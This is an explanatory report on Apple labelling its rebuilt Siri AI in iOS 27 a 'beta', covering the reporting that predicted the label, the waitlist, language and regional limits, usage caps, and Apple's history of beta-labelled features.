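# The "beta" label on Apple's rebuilt Siri in iOS 27

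## What is Siri AI, and what does "beta" mean on a released product?

Siri is the voice assistant on the iPhone, the Mac and most other Apple devices. Siri AI is Apple's name for a rebuilt version, which the company announced on 8 June 2026 and released on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. Apple released iOS 27 as finished software but labeled Siri AI a "beta", a term software companies normally use for products they are still testing. Bloomberg had reported in May that Apple might use the label.

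### What Siri AI does

People used the old Siri mostly for short commands, such as setting a timer or turning off the kitchen lights. Siri AI still takes commands, but users can also talk with it at length and ask follow-up questions. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) said that Siri AI can search the web to answer questions such as when the next solar eclipse will be. It can also search the user's messages, emails and photos to find, for example, a restaurant that a friend recommended or the hotel confirmation number in an old email.

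Siri AI can also work with whatever is on the screen. If a text arrives about a potluck dinner, the user can ask what to bring and then have Siri AI put a recipe into the Notes app. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists other actions users can request, such as moving a 2pm meeting to Thursday or sending the day's photos to a friend. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices. Apps from other companies are joining more slowly. Developers could begin connecting theirs in November, according to Hardy (2026) in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*.

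Many iPhone owners don't have Siri AI. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and at launch users also had to join a waitlist (MacRumors, *Reminder*, 2026). Siri AI worked only in English until late October, when Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Apple's notice about those languages, quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026), confirmed that Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union.

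### How it works, and what Google contributed

Siri AI runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they receive. Apple calls its own the Apple Foundation Models and describes five of them in a technical post. Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). The larger has 20 billion, uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, and runs only on Apple's more powerful devices. The other three run on servers, under a system called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read the personal data in a request. Software called the system orchestrator picks a model for each request based on how hard the request is and how much personal information it needs. The orchestrator can also use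 an index of the user's content, actions that apps offer, and Apple's own web knowledge service.

Google's role is easy to overstate or understate, partly because Apple's wording has changed. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies wrote that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of language models. By June, Apple was calling its models "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

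Apple executives gave the most specific account in a talk to the press after the June announcement. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then refined them with outputs from Gemini. Training one model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, added that Apple does not use any of the models that Google deploys to its customers, any of the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as its knowledge base.

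The statements are reasonably consistent for those four models, since Gemini helped to train them and they are Apple's. The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the hardest reasoning and tasks that need several tools, is less clear. Subramanya said only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. Federighi's denial covers models that Google deploys to customers, so it doesn't rule out a version of Gemini that Google adapted for Apple alone. Neither company's statements settle whether AFM 3 Cloud Pro is such a version.

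Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its most demanding AI work now runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, and that Apple devices will trust only server software that Apple has approved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), confirms that the two companies built this platform together. So Google supplied training material and computing power, and possibly more for the largest model. Siri AI is still a different product from the Gemini app, so a test of how often the Gemini app gets facts wrong would be weak evidence about Siri AI.

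### Why a language model gets things wrong differently

The old Siri mostly worked by matching a request to one of a fixed set of commands, and users usually noticed when the match failed. A commenter on MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* recalled asking who the Speaker of the House was and Siri answering, "I can't find any speakers in the house". That answer was useless, but it wouldn't have given anyone a false belief about Congress.

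A language model builds its answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word, given all the words so far. This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true. The likely sentence is usually true when the training text covered the subject thoroughly, but the model will often produce an equally fluent sentence when coverage was thin. If that sentence is false and the model presents it as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

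It helps that Siri AI can search the web or the user's mail before it answers, so it does not have to rely on what the model learned in training. But the model still writes the answer from the search results, and it can pick the wrong email, merge two bookings into one, or fill a gap with an invented detail, such as a confirmation number that looks just like a real one. Because Siri AI can also act inside apps, a misreading may lead it to move a meeting or message the wrong person.

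Apple's in-house graders score its models on truthfulness, along with qualities such as how well an answer follows instructions. But the main results Apple published in June are comparisons between models. Graders preferred the main server model's answer on 64.7 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7 percent. These figures don't give a hallucination rate, because a preferred answer can still be false.

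### Two things called "beta"

Apple uses "beta" both for a test version of a whole operating system and as a label on a single feature. Siri AI was a beta in both senses between June and September 2026, which has made the news coverage harder to follow.

Apple's operating-system betas follow a yearly cycle. Each June, Apple shows the next versions of its systems at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) and gives software developers a test copy, called the developer beta, the same day so that they can get their apps ready. A public beta follows in July for volunteers who sign up to try the software early. The finished system comes out in the autumn as a free update for everyone with a compatible device. The 2026 public release was on 14 September, according to MacTrast's *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates* (2026), and the 2025 release was also in September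 (Apple, 2025).

Apple then begins a smaller round of beta testing for the next update. Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* that developers received the first beta of iOS 27.2 on 16 September, two days after iOS 27 came out. Apple released the finished 27.2 on 26 October. A beta of this kind ends when the finished version replaces it.

A beta label on a single feature works differently, because Apple can keep it after the rest of the software is finished. Apple confirmed on 9 September that Siri AI would still be a beta when iOS 27 reached the public five days later, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026) noted that it was still a beta after the October update. The yearly release cycle sets no date for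 removing such a label.

The two kinds of beta also reach different people. Someone who installs a public beta has chosen unfinished software and has probably heard the advice to keep it off their main phone. A beta label on a feature reaches people who accepted an ordinary update. Siri AI falls somewhere in between, because its users had to join a waitlist, though signing up to get a new feature is not quite the same as volunteering to test it.

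It is not always clear which beta someone means. In the June post about its models, Apple promised to keep improving them "during the beta period", which could equally have meant the summer of testing before iOS 27 came out or the open-ended period in which Siri AI carries the label. Headlines also use the word in both senses. The "Siri AI beta" that gained five languages in October is the labelled feature, while the "iOS 27.3 beta" that opened Siri AI to other companies' apps a week later is a test version of the operating system.

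### From the 2024 preview to iOS 27

Siri AI arrived late, though how late depends on whether one counts from Apple's own promises or from dates that only journalists had given.

Apple previewed a more capable Siri on 10 June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence, its name for its generative AI features. MacRumors' *'Apple Intelligence' Personal AI Unveiled for iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2024) describes what Apple promised, including a Siri that could use what was on the screen and act in more apps "over time". Apple put no exact release date in writing, according to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*, but observers expected the features during the life of iOS 18, which came out that autumn. Verdict reports that Apple had projected them for 2025.

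On 7 March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features. In a statement to Axios (*Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025) and other outlets, the company said the work would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". That phrase was ambiguous, but Apple later gave the release year as 2026, and its January 2026 statement with Google said a more personalised Siri was "coming this year".

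The narrower dates came from reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. He wrote that Apple's internal target was iOS 26.4, an update for the first half of 2026, and as late as the end of January he expected Apple to show the new Siri in February. A week before the first test version of 26.4 appeared, he reported that the new Siri would miss that update after trouble in internal testing. Apple then told CNBC that it was still coming in 2026. The test version did not include the new Siri. MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* reported that spring that the first beta of iOS 26.5 lacked it too, and by then Gurman was pointing to iOS 27. Apple announced Siri AI for iOS 27 in June.

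MacRumors argued in February that missing 26.4 was not a second delay, since Apple had never named that update in public. This seems right on the public record, as Apple publicly postponed the new Siri only once, in March 2025, and kept its subsequent promise with the September 2026 release. By May 2026, AppleInsider was calling the new Siri two years late, which is fair if you count from iOS 18 in the autumn of 2024. Measured against the 2025 projection, Siri AI was between eight and twenty months late. The delay also led to a class action in the United States.

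Siri AI goes beyond the delayed 2024 features. The original preview focused mainly on tasks on the user's own device, such as finding things in messages and mail, reading the screen, and acting in apps. The old Siri could pass general questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Siri AI answers them itself, on almost any subject and at whatever length the user wants. Language models have many opportunities to hallucinate when answering such open-ended questions, so the assistant that Apple labelled a beta in 2026 could probably go wrong in more ways than the one it had postponed the year before.

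## What was reported in May 2026, and what did Apple ship?

Mark Gurman first reported the label on 17 May 2026 in Power On, his Bloomberg newsletter, about three weeks before Apple announced Siri AI. The same issue described a privacy setting that would delete old Siri conversations automatically, and some sites led with the setting instead of the label. Only Bloomberg subscribers can read Power On, so most people who heard about the label probably read another site's summary.

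### What Gurman wrote

*Apple's upcoming ChatGPT-like Siri will have auto-deleting chats* (Sellers, 2026) reprinted the key passage from Gurman. He stated as fact that test versions of iOS 27 inside Apple used the beta label for the new Siri and included a "toggle to leave the Siri beta". With WWDC a month away, he saw a "strong chance" that Apple would do the same in the developer betas and "even when iOS 27 ships this fall". He concluded that after a two-year delay, Apple "could still brand the new features as unfinished".

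The toggle was more informative than the word "beta" in an internal copy, which wouldn't have meant much by itself because all of iOS 27 was unfinished in May. A switch for leaving the Siri beta while staying on iOS 27 meant that Apple had built a way to run the new system without the new Siri. Apple would have had less need for that switch if it expected to finish Siri along with everything else.

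Gurman's argument from timing is stronger for the developer betas than for the public release. The first developer beta was due on 8 June, which left Apple little time to drop the label, but the public release was almost four months away, so Apple could have dropped it over the summer. Precedent was a better reason to expect the label in the autumn. 9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026) notes that Apple Intelligence also had a beta label when it first shipped in iOS 18. On that evidence, "strong chance" seems about right.

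### From "strong chance" to "will"

Some of the sites that passed the story on kept Gurman's uncertainty, and others lost it.

MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) had an accurate headline about the internal copies, but people who read only the headline could have thought it described the finished product. Gurman had written that there was a "strong chance" the label would appear in both the developer beta and the final version. The article was more cautious, keeping "strong chance" for the developer beta but saying the label would "potentially even" appear in the final version.

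9to5Mac wrote that Gurman "expects" the new Siri to launch with the label, and Sellers wrote that Gurman "thinks" it will. Both paraphrases are fair, though neither conveys how sure he was. Both sites also quoted the original passage, so readers could check.

AppleInsider was less careful. Its first paragraph said of the new Siri that "it will still be beta software when it does actually arrive", as if Apple had already decided. AppleInsider then attributed this unqualified claim to Gurman, who hadn't written it. Further down, the article was more tentative, saying that Apple was "believed" to be keeping the toggle at the public release and that "if true" this would make Siri a beta for everyone.

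PhoneArena hedged differently, writing in *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026) that Apple was "reportedly bringing back a 13-year-old Siri label this fall". (The 13 years run from 2013, when Apple took the beta label off the original Siri.) "Reportedly" attributes the claim to someone else without indicating that the source was unsure of it. By the end of the article, PhoneArena treated the label as settled and argued that it gave Apple a ready-made excuse.

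The reports that presented the beta label as certain turned out to be correct, but they overstated what was known in May, when Apple had announced nothing and nobody had reported a final decision.

### Apple's own announcements

In a preview of WWDC on 5 June, Gurman reported that Apple was still calling the new Siri a "beta" and a "preview" internally, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026). He also thought Apple might put some of the new features behind a waitlist in September, as it had with Apple Intelligence two years earlier. MacRumors took the internal wording to suggest that Apple wouldn't market the new Siri as finished software.

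Apple confirmed the "beta" label three days later. In the opening paragraph of its 8 June press release, it wrote that Siri AI's features "will be available as a beta to users later this year", and it repeated this in the availability notes at the end. Apple didn't use the word "preview", explain why it was calling Siri AI a beta, or give a date or condition for ending the beta.

The sentence, like Apple's phrase "the beta period", could have referred to the summer of testing, but it more naturally reads as a reference to the autumn release. In the notes, Apple limited the beta to people whose devices were set to English and promised to add languages quickly, which sounds more like the terms of a launch than of a summer test.

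Apple confirmed the label at its iPhone event on 9 September, five days before the release. It had also told the public about the label three months before the release. News coverage of the release used the word "beta" too, as in iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). People who followed the announcements would have expected the label, but many iPhone owners don't follow them and would have first seen it on their phones.

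### Where users see the word

The beta label appears mainly in the Settings app. During the summer, developers who reached the front of the waitlist saw a "Try New Siri" option. After they tapped it, the Settings entry changed to "Siri (Beta)", according to *iOS 27 Beta 1*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

The testers in that thread reported that their phones showed the new label but the old Siri still answered when they spoke to it, so they couldn't rely on the label to know which Siri they had. One fixed the problem by going back to iOS 26 and setting up the phone from scratch, without a backup. Another still had the problem in the eighth test version, shortly before the public release.

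In the finished software, the word "beta" appears on the button that turns on Siri AI. *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026) gives the steps as of early November: open Settings, select Siri, and tap "Try Siri AI (Beta)". The user then goes through voice selection, enrolment and privacy settings. Apple's support page on getting started with Apple Intelligence also uses the label "Siri AI (Beta)".

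The main text of Apple's marketing page for Apple Intelligence and Siri, however, didn't contain the word "beta" in late November. Apple introduces Siri AI as "your most helpful and trusted AI assistant" and says it is available in select languages. Someone deciding whether to buy an iPhone could read all of that text and learn that Siri AI is a beta only later, from the button in Settings.

### Did the toggle ship?

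Apple did ship a way to opt out of the Siri AI beta, at least on the Mac. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Andrew Cunningham's review of macOS 27 for Ars Technica. Cunningham found that users who opt out can turn Siri off completely or go back to the old Siri, which Apple now calls "Siri Classic". Either choice also restores the earlier design of Spotlight, the Mac's search tool.

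In May, users could turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole, and 9to5Mac couldn't tell whether the Siri toggle would be separate from that switch. Cunningham also found in his review that macOS 27 has a separate toggle for leaving the Siri beta, but users can no longer turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole.

Gurman's May report covered only how to opt out of the new Siri. In the released version, iPhone owners also have to opt in, and they keep the old Siri until they do. Even after the waitlist ended, anyone who turned on Siri AI had to tap a button with the word "beta" on it, though they may not have given the word much thought.

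### The waitlist

Apple introduced the waitlist three days after Gurman suggested there might be one. Developers who installed the first iOS 27 beta on 8 June had to request Siri AI separately. They opened the new Siri menu in Settings, tapped "Join Waitlist", and waited for a notification from Apple (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI*). Some testers waited up to a week, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches*.

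In August, MacRumors forum member pdfu found signs in the seventh test version that Apple would keep the waitlist for the public release. Apple would show each person an estimated wait, which it could adjust from its servers according to demand and capacity. People who had got Siri AI during testing wouldn't have to queue again.

One forum member, Pdfu, wrote in the comments that a waitlist lets Apple spread out downloads and server requests. Pdfu said each device has to download more than 10 GB of model data, and most requests, apart from basic ones, use Apple's servers. The storage figures on Apple's support page are consistent with this explanation, with up to 14 GB listed for Apple Intelligence on more powerful devices and up to 8 GB on other iPhones, iPads and Macs.

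AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) describes the release-day waitlist. It was still slowing the rollout a week later, according to *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (Wankhede, 2026). Apple dropped the waitlist in early November, a little over seven weeks after the release. Vegvari cites a 9to5Mac report of 4 November and an updated Apple support document, under which Siri AI starts to download as soon as the user turns it on. Apple kept the right to bring the waitlist back when demand is high. AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reports that the site tested the change on Friday 6 November and got in at once.

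Apple's waitlist seems to have been more a way to ration downloads and server time than a sign that the new Siri was unfinished. Apple tied the wait to demand, and it kept the beta label when it ended the waitlist. MacRumors, in its summary of the 5 June report, had presented a possible waitlist as a result of the beta label, as if Apple would limit access because Siri wasn't ready. If that had been the main reason, Apple would probably have removed the label and the waitlist together, or at least announced some improvement when the waitlist ended.

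### Languages and devices

At its September event, Apple promised that Siri AI would support five more languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple released them on 26 October with iOS 27.2.

Apple Intelligence as a whole supported more languages than Siri AI. Apple announced in September that Apple Intelligence would support 16 languages in that month's releases, 9to5Mac reported. A German speaker could therefore use some of Apple Intelligence in September but couldn't talk to Siri AI in German, even after iOS 27.2. After the October update, Siri AI worked in six of the 16 languages, and the ten still missing included Italian, Dutch and both forms of Chinese.

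On 13 October, Apple announced a $149 HomePod mini speaker with Siri AI and a new Apple TV box that supports it, according to MacRumors. So Apple was using Siri AI to help sell new hardware while still labelling it a beta on the iPhone.

### The European Union and China

Siri AI is missing from the iPhone and iPad in the European Union because of a dispute over competition law. Apple announced this on 8 June, the same day it announced Siri AI, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company had spent several months proposing ways to offer Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants", and EU regulators had accepted none of them. The regulators might describe the proposals differently.

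EU users can get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. Apple's statements about the Apple Watch have been inconsistent. Its main press release of 8 June listed the Watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU, but the heading of its statement on the Digital Markets Act mentioned only the Mac and Vision Pro systems. By October, Apple's notice about the new languages listed the Watch among the devices without Siri AI in the EU, probably because a Watch must be paired with a nearby iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence, and iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI.

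In China the restriction is wider. Apple wrote in June that neither Siri AI nor its other new AI features would be available there while it worked through regulatory requirements, and its wording was almost the same in early November. According to its support page, Apple Intelligence doesn't work on devices bought in mainland China. It also doesn't work on a device bought elsewhere if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there, so a visitor with a foreign device and account can keep using it. Around the start of November, MacRumors reported in a headline that iOS 27.3 would enable some Apple Intelligence features in China, but the headline doesn't establish that Siri AI is one of them.

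Neither absence is strong evidence of whether Siri AI is finished. Apple attributes both to regulation, and the same rules would presumably apply without the beta label.

### Usage limits

Apple said from the start that Siri AI would have usage limits, but it has changed its account of when they apply.

At the June keynote, Craig Federighi said some features would have usage limits because they rely on powerful server models, and that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would allow more use, according to 9to5Mac. iPhone in Canada's *New AI Siri Compatible Devices* (2026) adds that the limits would be daily and would cover features such as advanced image generation. Apple repeated both points on 9 September. Engadget reported that the daily limits would apply to Siri AI requests that need Apple's cloud models.

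Apple's support page from September is unclear about whether the limits started with the public release, as a listener would probably have expected. In the first sentence, Apple writes that some features "have usage limits", but two paragraphs later it writes that it "will implement usage limits on these and other" features in the future. The list of affected features begins with Siri AI. Apple also describes users as having "enhanced access" from the new releases onward. Most likely, Apple started with loose limits, or none that most people would notice, and planned to tighten them later.

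By early November, Apple was writing about the limits in the present tense. Its guide to getting started with Apple Intelligence describes features that depend on server models, again including Siri AI, as "subject to daily usage limits". Apple now uses the future tense only for the paid option, writing that expanded access "will be available for a fee".

Neither support page gives a number of requests per day. Apple writes that the limits can vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and how busy its system is, and that users who reach a limit must wait before using the feature again. The support pages also mention a fee for more access but don't connect it to iCloud+. Apple said in June and September that most iCloud+ plans would include more access, so it may mean the existing subscription or something new. The pages also don't rule out charging for extra use of Siri AI while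 it is still a beta.

### Is Siri AI still a beta?

Siri probably still had the beta label in early December 2026, but the last direct confirmation is about a month older. On 6 November, Vegvari described the button in Settings as "Try Siri AI (Beta)". The Apple support page from about the same time also has "Siri AI (Beta)". That page is recent enough to list the folding iPhone Duo, which Apple released in October. The label was therefore still in use after the public release, the October update and the end of the waitlist.

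The late-November marketing page leaves the word "beta" out of its main text, but this is weak evidence that Apple has since removed the label. Marketing pages often leave such qualifications to the small print, and Apple would have good reason to publicise the end of the beta. The iOS 27.3 update would have been a natural time to drop the label, but the main reported change to Siri AI in that update's first test version was that it opened to other companies' apps.

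### The forecasts and what happened

| Forecast | Source and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beta label in the developer betas | Gurman, 17 May: "strong chance" | Correct. Testers saw "Siri (Beta)" in Settings. |
| Beta label at the public release | Gurman, 17 May: "strong chance" | Correct. Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September. |
| Toggle to leave the beta at the public release | Gurman, 17 May: "strong chance" | Correct on the Mac, where users can return to "Siri Classic". |
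| Waitlist for some features in September | Gurman, 5 June: "possible" | Correct, and for all of Siri AI. Apple dropped it in early November. |
| Apple won't market the new Siri as finished | MacRumors, 5 June, from Gurman's report | Mixed. Apple's June announcement used "beta"; the main text of its November marketing page did not. |
| Five more languages in October | Apple, 9 September | Correct. They arrived on 26 October. |
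| Daily limits, with more use on most iCloud+ plans | Apple, 8 June and 9 September | Partly fulfilled. Limits applied by early November, when paid access was still to come. |

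## How has Apple used the word "beta" before?

Siri AI is the second version of Siri that Apple has released to the public as a beta. The first was the original Siri, which had the label from October 2011 until September 2013. Siri then went without the label for thirteen years. During that time Apple put the label on several other features, and one of those betas covered parts of Siri.

### The first Siri

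Apple announced Siri with the iPhone 4S on 4 October 2011. Apple (2011) named Siri in the subtitle and opening paragraph of its press release. The word "beta" came near the end, in the paragraph on prices and release dates, where Apple wrote that Siri would be "available in beta" in English, French and German. Apple (2026) used the word in the first paragraph of its Siri AI announcement.

In 2011 Apple explained what it meant by "beta", which it hasn't done for Siri AI. Phil Schiller, then Apple's head of marketing, told the launch audience that "by beta we mean we'll add more languages and services over time", according to AppAdvice's *Apple Announces New Service* (2011). In that explanation, Schiller implied that Siri was incomplete but didn't warn users that it might misunderstand them or give a wrong answer.

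Siri lacked many features at launch, especially outside the United States. Engadget's *Siri limited outside the US; international improvements coming in 2012* (2011) reported on release day that users elsewhere couldn't look up local businesses or get directions and traffic. Answers from Wolfram Alpha, a service for factual and mathematical questions, were available only in English-speaking countries. MacRumors' *Siri* (2011) pointed out that Apple had demonstrated maps and local search at the launch event. Apple promised in its Siri FAQ to bring both to more countries in 2012 and to add support for Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

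Siri also had faults that more languages and services wouldn't fix. It had a long outage in November 2011, less than a month after release. The Los Angeles Times' *iPhone 4S problem* (2011) repeated TechCrunch's comment that a long outage still mattered, even for a beta, because Siri was so heavily promoted. 9to5Mac's *Nearly two years after launch, Siri seems to exit 'beta'* described bugs, slow loading and unreliable servers in Siri's early days.

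### Advertising a beta

Apple advertised Siri even while it was in beta. In April 2012 it began showing television ads in which Samuel L. Jackson and Zooey Deschanel used Siri to find restaurants and shops, make appointments and play music. PCWorld remarked that Apple was using celebrities to endorse a beta product. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Siri takes a star turn*, called Siri "a little flaky" but still one of the phone's main attractions. He noticed that Apple had been selling Siri as a business tool for people on the move and was now selling it as a quirky friend.

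The ads mainly showed location features that worked only in the United States, according to Stuff's *New iPhone 4S Siri ads star Samuel L Jackson and Zooey Deschanel*. The ads were on American television, so this was less misleading than it sounds. The better complaint is that Siri worked more smoothly in the ads than it did for many owners. Cult of Mac, looking back at a later ad with the director Martin Scorsese, wrote that it "seriously oversells Siri's skills". The campaign also led to a lawsuit.

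In October 2011, Apple's website called Siri a beta only in a footnote, which also warned about mobile data charges. MacStories' *There Are Some Siri Limitations Outside The US* quoted the footnote that month. The main text of Apple's marketing page for Siri AI also omits the word "beta".

### How the first label went

Apple seems to have dropped the label without announcing it. In mid-September 2013, a few days before it released iOS 7, Apple changed the footnote on its Siri page. 9to5Mac compared the two versions and found that the opening words before the list of devices had changed from "Siri is available in Beta only on" to "Siri is available on". Apple kept the rest almost word for word, including the warning that Siri might not be available in all languages or areas.

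Siri had improved a good deal by then. It gained Japanese in early 2012. That June, Apple (2012) announced that iOS 6 would add more languages, sports scores, restaurant recommendations and film listings. With iOS 7, Apple added new voices and answers from Wikipedia, and 9to5Mac found that many of the server errors and long delays had gone. Apple had done what Schiller promised and had also made Siri more dependable.

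Siri still failed on simple questions. In the Los Angeles Times' *Siri finally exits beta; you could also use Google Voice Search* (2013), a reporter asked it how tall the basketball player Yao Ming is and who the Spice Girls were. Siri couldn't answer either question, but Google's voice search app answered both. The article came out two days before iOS 7, so the reporter may have been using the older version of Siri.

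A Norwegian reader commenting on the 9to5Mac article couldn't understand how Apple could stop calling Siri a beta when it supported so few of the iPhone's languages. The objection was reasonable by Schiller's definition, but Apple could always add another language or service, so there was never a clear point at which to drop the label under that definition.

### Is the label a break with habit?

On 11 May 2026, six days before Gurman's report about Siri, Apple began releasing another feature as a beta. 9to5Mac was therefore closer to the truth in writing that launching features with a beta label was "by no means a new thing for Apple" than PhoneArena, which wrote that month that Apple was reviving an old playbook, though "a dusty one".

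That feature was end-to-end encryption for RCS, the texting standard that iPhones use to exchange messages with Android phones. With this encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message. Apple put the words "in beta" in the headline of its announcement. RCS encryption doesn't involve generative AI, so Apple hasn't used the label only for features whose output is hard to predict.

An earlier example is Portrait mode, a camera feature that blurs the background of a photo. Apple announced it with the iPhone 7 Plus in September 2016 and released it on 24 October in iOS 10.1. Apple's *Portrait mode now available on iPhone 7 Plus with iOS 10.1* (2016) has "(Beta)" in a heading and promises "enhancements in future iOS updates", which is close to what Schiller had promised for Siri. Every iPhone 7 Plus owner could use Portrait mode without installing beta software.

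Apple advertised Portrait mode during its beta too. According to AppleInsider's *Inside iOS 11*, the feature was at the centre of the "Shot on iPhone" campaign and had several ads devoted to it. Apple removed the label in a test version of iOS 11 in August 2017 and released the finished iOS 11 that September. By then users could remove the blur after taking a photo. Apple (2017) had promised that Portrait mode would work with the phone's flash, image stabilisation and HDR, a technique for keeping detail in very bright and very dark areas.

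Personas had obvious faults when Apple released them as a beta with the Vision Pro headset in February 2024. They are 3D likenesses that stand in for people wearing the headset during video calls, and many people found them unsettling because they looked almost human. Mayo's *Apple overhauls Vision Pro Personas feature, now with much higher-quality 3D avatars* describes gradual improvements followed by a much larger one in visionOS 26, with sharper faces, better hair and skin, and a full side profile. Apple took Personas out of beta with that release, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple gave Vision Pro two big, very needed upgrades recently*.

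In April 2024, Apple added Spatial Personas, which seem to share a room with the user instead of appearing in a video tile. MacRumors' *Spatial Personas Coming to Apple Vision Pro in Beta Today* (2024) called this a "public beta", but it was a feature labelled beta, like Siri AI.

Apple did the same in September 2025 with Live Translation on AirPods, which lets people hear a translation of what someone says to them in person. In a footnote to that month's announcement, Apple (2025) described it as "available in beta" in five languages. By early November 2026, Apple listed it without the label and had added Italian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

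So the label's return was unusual for Siri but not for Apple. For most of the time since February 2024, Apple's finished software has included at least one beta feature, and often more than one.

### Did the Apple Intelligence beta include Siri?

The largest of these betas was Apple Intelligence, which complicates PhoneArena's claim that Siri hadn't carried the label since 2013.

In mid-2024, Apple announced at the top of its Apple Intelligence marketing page that it was "coming in beta" later that year. On the same page, Apple said Apple Intelligence would make possible a redesigned Siri with better language understanding and the option to type requests. Apple released the first features on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1. The press release (Apple, 2024) has a section on a "more natural and conversational Siri" but doesn't contain the word "beta".

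In a 2025 version of its support page, Apple described Apple Intelligence as "available in beta" from iOS 18.1 onward and listed its features. The list includes "Siri enhancements", such as a new look, a more natural voice, typed requests, better handling of requests when people stumble over their words, and answers to questions about Apple products. It also includes the link to ChatGPT within Siri.

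Parts of Siri were therefore in beta from October 2024 on devices that could run Apple Intelligence. Siri on an iPhone 14 still had no beta features. PhoneArena's claim is wrong about Siri's features but right about Siri as a whole, since Apple doesn't seem to have called the assistant itself a beta between 2013 and 2026.

The 2024 release is also the closest precedent for how Apple introduced Siri AI. Brome (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Launches in Beta, Requires Opt-In and Waitlist*, describes a beta inside finished system software. People had to request access in Settings and then wait, usually for a few hours. By 2025, according to the support page, people on current software no longer had to request access. The models could start downloading after an ordinary update, but Apple still called Apple Intelligence a beta. Apple could likewise turn on Siri AI for everyone before removing the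 label.

Apple hasn't given a date for the end of the Apple Intelligence beta, but its announcements narrow it down. On 15 September 2025, Apple wrote that Apple Intelligence "is available in beta" in nine languages. On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) wrote that it "is available" in 16 languages, with no mention of a beta. Apple probably dropped the label between those dates. But the June sentence comes from notes about iOS 27, so Apple may have kept the label on the existing version until September 2026.

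During the beta, Apple added languages and features, and it had to deal with false news summaries in late 2024 and early 2025. But the more capable Siri, an important part of the original plan, was still missing in June 2026.

Apple announced Siri AI as a beta on the same day it described Apple Intelligence without that label. In effect, the label went from covering the whole set of features to covering only the assistant. Apple's support page from early November also uses "beta" only for Siri AI, and lists new tools for editing photos, making images and organising browser tabs without the label. Apple therefore doesn't label every new generative AI feature a beta, and chose to do so for Siri AI specifically.

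### How long the betas lasted

The table shows rounded months, counted from the day each feature reached ordinary users. For features that may still be in beta, the count runs to early December 2026.

| Feature | Label appeared | Label went | Months in beta | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Siri | 14 October 2011 | 18 September 2013, with iOS 7 | 23 | More languages and services, new voices, fewer server errors |
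| Portrait mode | 24 October 2016 | September 2017, with iOS 11 | 11 | Removable blur; support for flash, stabilisation and HDR |
| Personas | February 2024 | 15 September 2025, with visionOS 26 | 19 | Much more lifelike faces, full side profile |
| Apple Intelligence | 28 October 2024 | Probably between 15 September 2025 and 8 June 2026 | Probably 11 to 19 | From US English only to as many as 16 languages; more features |
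| Live Translation on AirPods | 15 September 2025 | By early November 2026 | Under 14 | Four more languages |
| Encrypted RCS | 11 May 2026 | No known end date | Nearly 7, if still in beta | Not known |
| Siri AI | 14 September 2026 | Still labelled in early November 2026 | Nearly 3, if still in beta | Five more languages so far; no waitlist |

The first six rows are an incomplete list of Apple's earlier betas. They cover well-known features whose labels are easy to trace through announcements and news coverage, so a beta that ended quietly after a few weeks could easily be missing. The table also leaves out all the features that Apple released without a beta label, so it can't show how often Apple uses one. These examples are enough to refute the idea that Apple had given up the practice, but too few for a reliable average of how long its betas last.

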